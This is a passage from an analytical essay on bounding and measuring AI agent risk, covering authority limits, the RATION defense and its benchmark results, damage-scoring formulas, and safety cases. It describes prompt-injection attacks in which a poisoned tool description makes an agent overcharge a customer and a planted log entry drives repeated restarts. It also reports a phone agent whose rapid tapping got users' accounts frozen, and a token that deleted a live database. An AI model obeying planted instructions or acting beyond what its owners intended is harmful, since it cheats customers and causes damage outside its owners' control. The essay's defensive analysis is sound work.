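But the testers also have to decide whether each result is right. Software can check whether a refund exceeded $200, but a person or another model has to judge whether a reply misled a customer. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000 would raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 clean tasks, few enough for staff to review. Missed failures are worse, because nobody reviews the replies the grader approved.

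In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined whether failure-free testing, reliability trends, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice could make up for each other's weaknesses. Combining them supports stronger claims than any one alone, but not claims of very high reliability. Littlewood later wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability engineers can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

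Modest levels of reliability are still worth measuring. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where reliability can be quantified, a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. The support company can test for a failure rate of one in 10,000 on ordinary refund requests, but not for one in a billion.

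### Does bounded authority mean bounded harm?

Limiting an agent's authority seems to avoid the need to count failures. The argument is that an agent with limited authority can do only limited harm, however often it fails. Huang and Zhou make a version of this argument about Codex CLI, a coding agent, writing that it can run without asking for approval because its sandbox "guarantees bounded damage".

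The argument needs four premises:

1. The list of what the agent can do is complete.
2. The authorization gate works, and so does everything else in the trusted base.
3. The limit counts effects outside the system.
4. Permitted actions cannot themselves do unacceptable harm.

PocketOS's lost database is a counterexample to the first premise. The company had created a token to manage web addresses, but the token could also delete live data. A list based on the token's intended purpose would have missed this. Tracing what each credential actually allows would have caught it, but would not catch a vulnerability that nobody knows about.

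In the *RATION* experiments, the trusted base failed. *RATION* assumes that the descriptions of an agent's tools are trustworthy, but the benchmark let attackers edit them. In one task, a user asked how much she owed on her internet bill. An attacker had added a false rule to the billing tool's description, requiring the agent to round the amount up to the next $10. The agent looked up the right customer, received the figure $75.89 and told her $80.00. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run and repeated the strongest attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from 15.7% to 1.2%.

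Harm can come from outside the system, as it did with the Doubao AI Phone, which has a built-in agent that can tap the screen. Shi and colleagues describe reports from December 2025 that the agent tapped much faster than a person while trying to buy tickets and flash-sale goods. Services including WeChat and Alipay treated the agent as a bot and froze users' accounts. The owners had given the agent permission to tap, and no attacker was involved. A list of everything the agent could change on the phone would not have included an account freeze by another company.

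The fourth premise fails whenever a permitted action is harmful in itself or through repetition. *RATION* gives the example of an agent that may restart a service. A planted log entry could make the agent restart it repeatedly, so that customers can never use it, even though the rules allow each restart. Most of the direct-harm attacks that got past Muruaga's gateway used a single permitted action.

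Tighter limits don't always help. Jarmak cites an account of a year of agent deployments inside an organization, in which agents whose permissions were too narrow made decisions based on incomplete information.

Despite these objections, harm that has to pass through a working gate can't exceed the gate's limit. The support company can know that automatic refunds will cost at most $2,000 a day, even if it doesn't know what else a hijacked agent might cost it.

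### Putting numbers on risk

*RATION*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers, applies an idea from a 2004 report by JASON, a group that advises the US government on science and security. A system measures the risk of each access, keeps a running total and compares it with a threshold.

*RATION* takes some limits from the user's request, such as one permitted email recipient, at most $200 per transfer or at most three emails. It takes others from past runs of similar tasks. A tool is allowed if agents used it in those runs. The thresholds for tool calls, calls that change something and the amount of text processed are normally set at the 95th percentile. A language model prepares the limits before the task starts, and ordinary software then checks every call against them.

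If a call breaks a limit from the request or uses a tool that isn't allowed, the software blocks it. If the agent only exceeds a threshold based on past runs, the software holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises that threshold by half. After six such warnings, the threshold is more than 11 times its original value, so it interrupts unusual behavior without capping it.

The researchers tested *RATION* on four benchmarks, using GPT-5.4 on DTap and the older GPT-4.1 on the others.

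| Benchmark | Attack success without defense | Attack success with *RATION* | Tasks completed without attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

These are good results, especially because the agents stayed useful. On AgentDyn, CaMeL let fewer attacks succeed (0.2%) but completed none of the ordinary tasks. Still, about one attack in six succeeded on DTap, the hardest benchmark.

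Most of the improvement came from ordinary limits. On AgentDyn, the limits taken from users' requests cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. The list of allowed tools cut it to 5.9%, and the thresholds from past runs cut it to 1.4%. On DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds didn't reduce successful attacks.

*RATION* also eliminated unsafe behavior in two of the Cornell scenarios, one with a missing web page and one with a site that refused further requests. These scenarios had only 12 and 18 tasks. With no failures in 12 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

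The thresholds measure activity rather than harm, so a single call that deletes a database may count for less than a thousand harmless searches. *RATION* sensibly keeps each quantity separate instead of combining them into one risk score.

### Would two assessors get the same score?

Other researchers do combine different kinds of damage. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, defines a Blast Radius Index for an action as

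*w*₁ × data stolen + *w*₂ × files changed + *w*₃ × privileges gained,

where each kind of damage is on a common scale and the weights add up to 1. The formula leaves the choice of weights to the assessor. It also has no term for money, so $120,000 in fraudulent refunds would score zero if the attack took no data, changed no files and gained no privileges.

Muruaga's resource scores are weighted averages of the number affected, irreversibility and sensitivity, with default weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Shi and colleagues use much the same three factors but take the highest score rather than averaging them. The table applies both methods to Muruaga's illustrative factor scores, along with a version of the average that swaps the weights for the number affected and sensitivity.

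| Resource | Factor scores | Muruaga's weights | Changed weights | Highest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer record | 0.6, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Outside email | 0.7, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| Live database | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.9 |

Changing the weights reverses the order of the customer record and the outside email. Scoring each resource by its highest factor moves the live database from first place to last. Two assessors could therefore agree on every factor score and still disagree about which resource needs the most protection. In practice, they would probably disagree about the factor scores too.

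Muruaga acknowledges that different security teams may write different rules, and proposes measuring the share of prohibited outcomes that the rules cover. But each team compares its rules with its own list of outcomes, so two teams with different lists could both report 100%. The theorem about delegation can't show which team's rules are better, because it holds for any consistent scores. If someone gave the live database a score of 0.01, the proof would still be valid, but the budget would barely protect the database.

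Other measures are more repeatable but can miss how serious an attack is. *MemSentry* (2026), a framework for detecting poisoned memory, defines "attack radius" as the share of a system's components that an operation can affect, directly or through other components. Two people using the same diagram of the system would get the same figure. But in a system of 20 components, an attack that reaches only the customer database scores 5%, while one that reaches ten harmless display programs scores 50%. Drawing the diagram with fewer, larger components would change both figures.

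*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) measures an agent's direct radius as the greatest distance between any two of its actions, and sets the radius to zero if the agent has fewer than two. An agent whose only action is deleting the customer database therefore has a direct radius of zero. The direct radius may be a reasonable measure of how varied an agent's powers are, but not of how much damage the agent can do.

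Stating limits in ordinary units avoids much of this trouble. If the support agent can refund at most $4,000 in ten minutes, open one record per ticket and email only the customer who wrote in, two assessors who inspect the same settings should agree on all three limits. They may still disagree about whether losing $4,000 is worse than exposing a record, but the company's managers can settle that question openly instead of leaving it implicit in a weight.

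### What a guarantee can cover

Hard caps on money, records and network routes are the best candidates for a guarantee. An engineer can prove that a short program never pays more than its daily limit, whatever a malicious email contains. She can then test the live system by trying to exceed that limit, open a second customer's record, or connect to an address that isn't on the approved list.

A model update doesn't invalidate the proof either, because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the model. The proof about the refund counter holds until someone changes the counter or gives the agent another way to pay, whereas tests of the agent's behavior may need repeating every two months.

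Such proofs are practical only if the company keeps the gate simple. Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is manageable only when engineers design the system for it, and that reliability analysis needs a small number of interacting parts. A gate that compares two numbers is easier to verify than one that uses a language model to judge whether a refund seems reasonable, though the language model may catch fraud that the simple gate would miss. The company could use both, with the simple gate making the final decision.

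A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. The support company's might include these claims:

| Claim | Support | Main assumption | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic refunds never exceed $2,000 a day | Proof, plus attempts to exceed the cap | Every automatic refund goes through one counter | A new payment route |
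| A hijacked agent can open only the current ticket's record | Tests of the agent's credential | The ticket identifies the right customer | A way to forge the sender |
| Fewer than one ordinary email in 10,000 leads to a serious mistake | 30,000 clean, checked tasks | Future emails resemble the tested ones | A model update or a new product |
| Customers can tolerate a day's delay in refunds | Managers' judgement | Customers know whom to contact in an emergency | Complaints or a change in the law |

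After a model update, the company has to repeat the test in the third row but can keep the proof in the first. A single overall safety score would not show which work to redo.

Sanders's team built an argument of this kind for DPASA. The team broke the military's requirements into smaller claims and supported them with logic, experiments and a model. The argument rested on explicit assumptions, such as that secret keys were protected from theft and that there were no malicious insiders, so readers could see which assumption the red teams' inside access later violated.

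A safety case can still be misleading, because the people who write it usually want to deploy the system, and an assumption that nobody thought of won't be listed. The company should have someone outside the project look for missing assumptions and test whether the listed ones can fail.

### Security claims that nobody can disprove

Safety cases tend to grow, because it is easier to add a safeguard than to justify removing one. Cormac Herley's 2016 paper, *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains part of the reason. Although an observed attack can show that a system is insecure, no observation can show that it is secure against every attack, so nobody can disprove the claim that a system is insecure without a particular safeguard. If a company goes without the safeguard for ten years and nothing happens, the safeguard's defenders can say that the company was lucky or hasn't noticed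 the breach.

New attacks can therefore justify adding safeguards, but a lack of attacks never proves that an existing safeguard is unnecessary. This matters for AI agents because safeguards have drawbacks. Muruaga's gateway reduced the number of tasks agents completed, and every extra approval prompt takes up some of the reviewers' attention.

Herley's argument also applies to "assume breach", since no period without a breach could disprove the claim that one is coming. The rule is better understood as a decision that weighs the expense of a precaution against the loss it could prevent. A narrow credential costs little and could prevent a large loss, so it is worth having even if the chance of a breach is uncertain. A second model that reviews every email costs more and may share the first one's weaknesses, so the company should ask for evidence that it stops attacks the other limits would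 miss.

Companies can also make their claims easier to disprove. There is no decisive test for "the agent is insecure without a second reviewer", but a company could decisively test the claim that "the second reviewer stops at least half of the attacks in this set". It could also claim that "automatic refunds never exceed $2,000 a day", which a single refund that takes the day's total over the cap would disprove.
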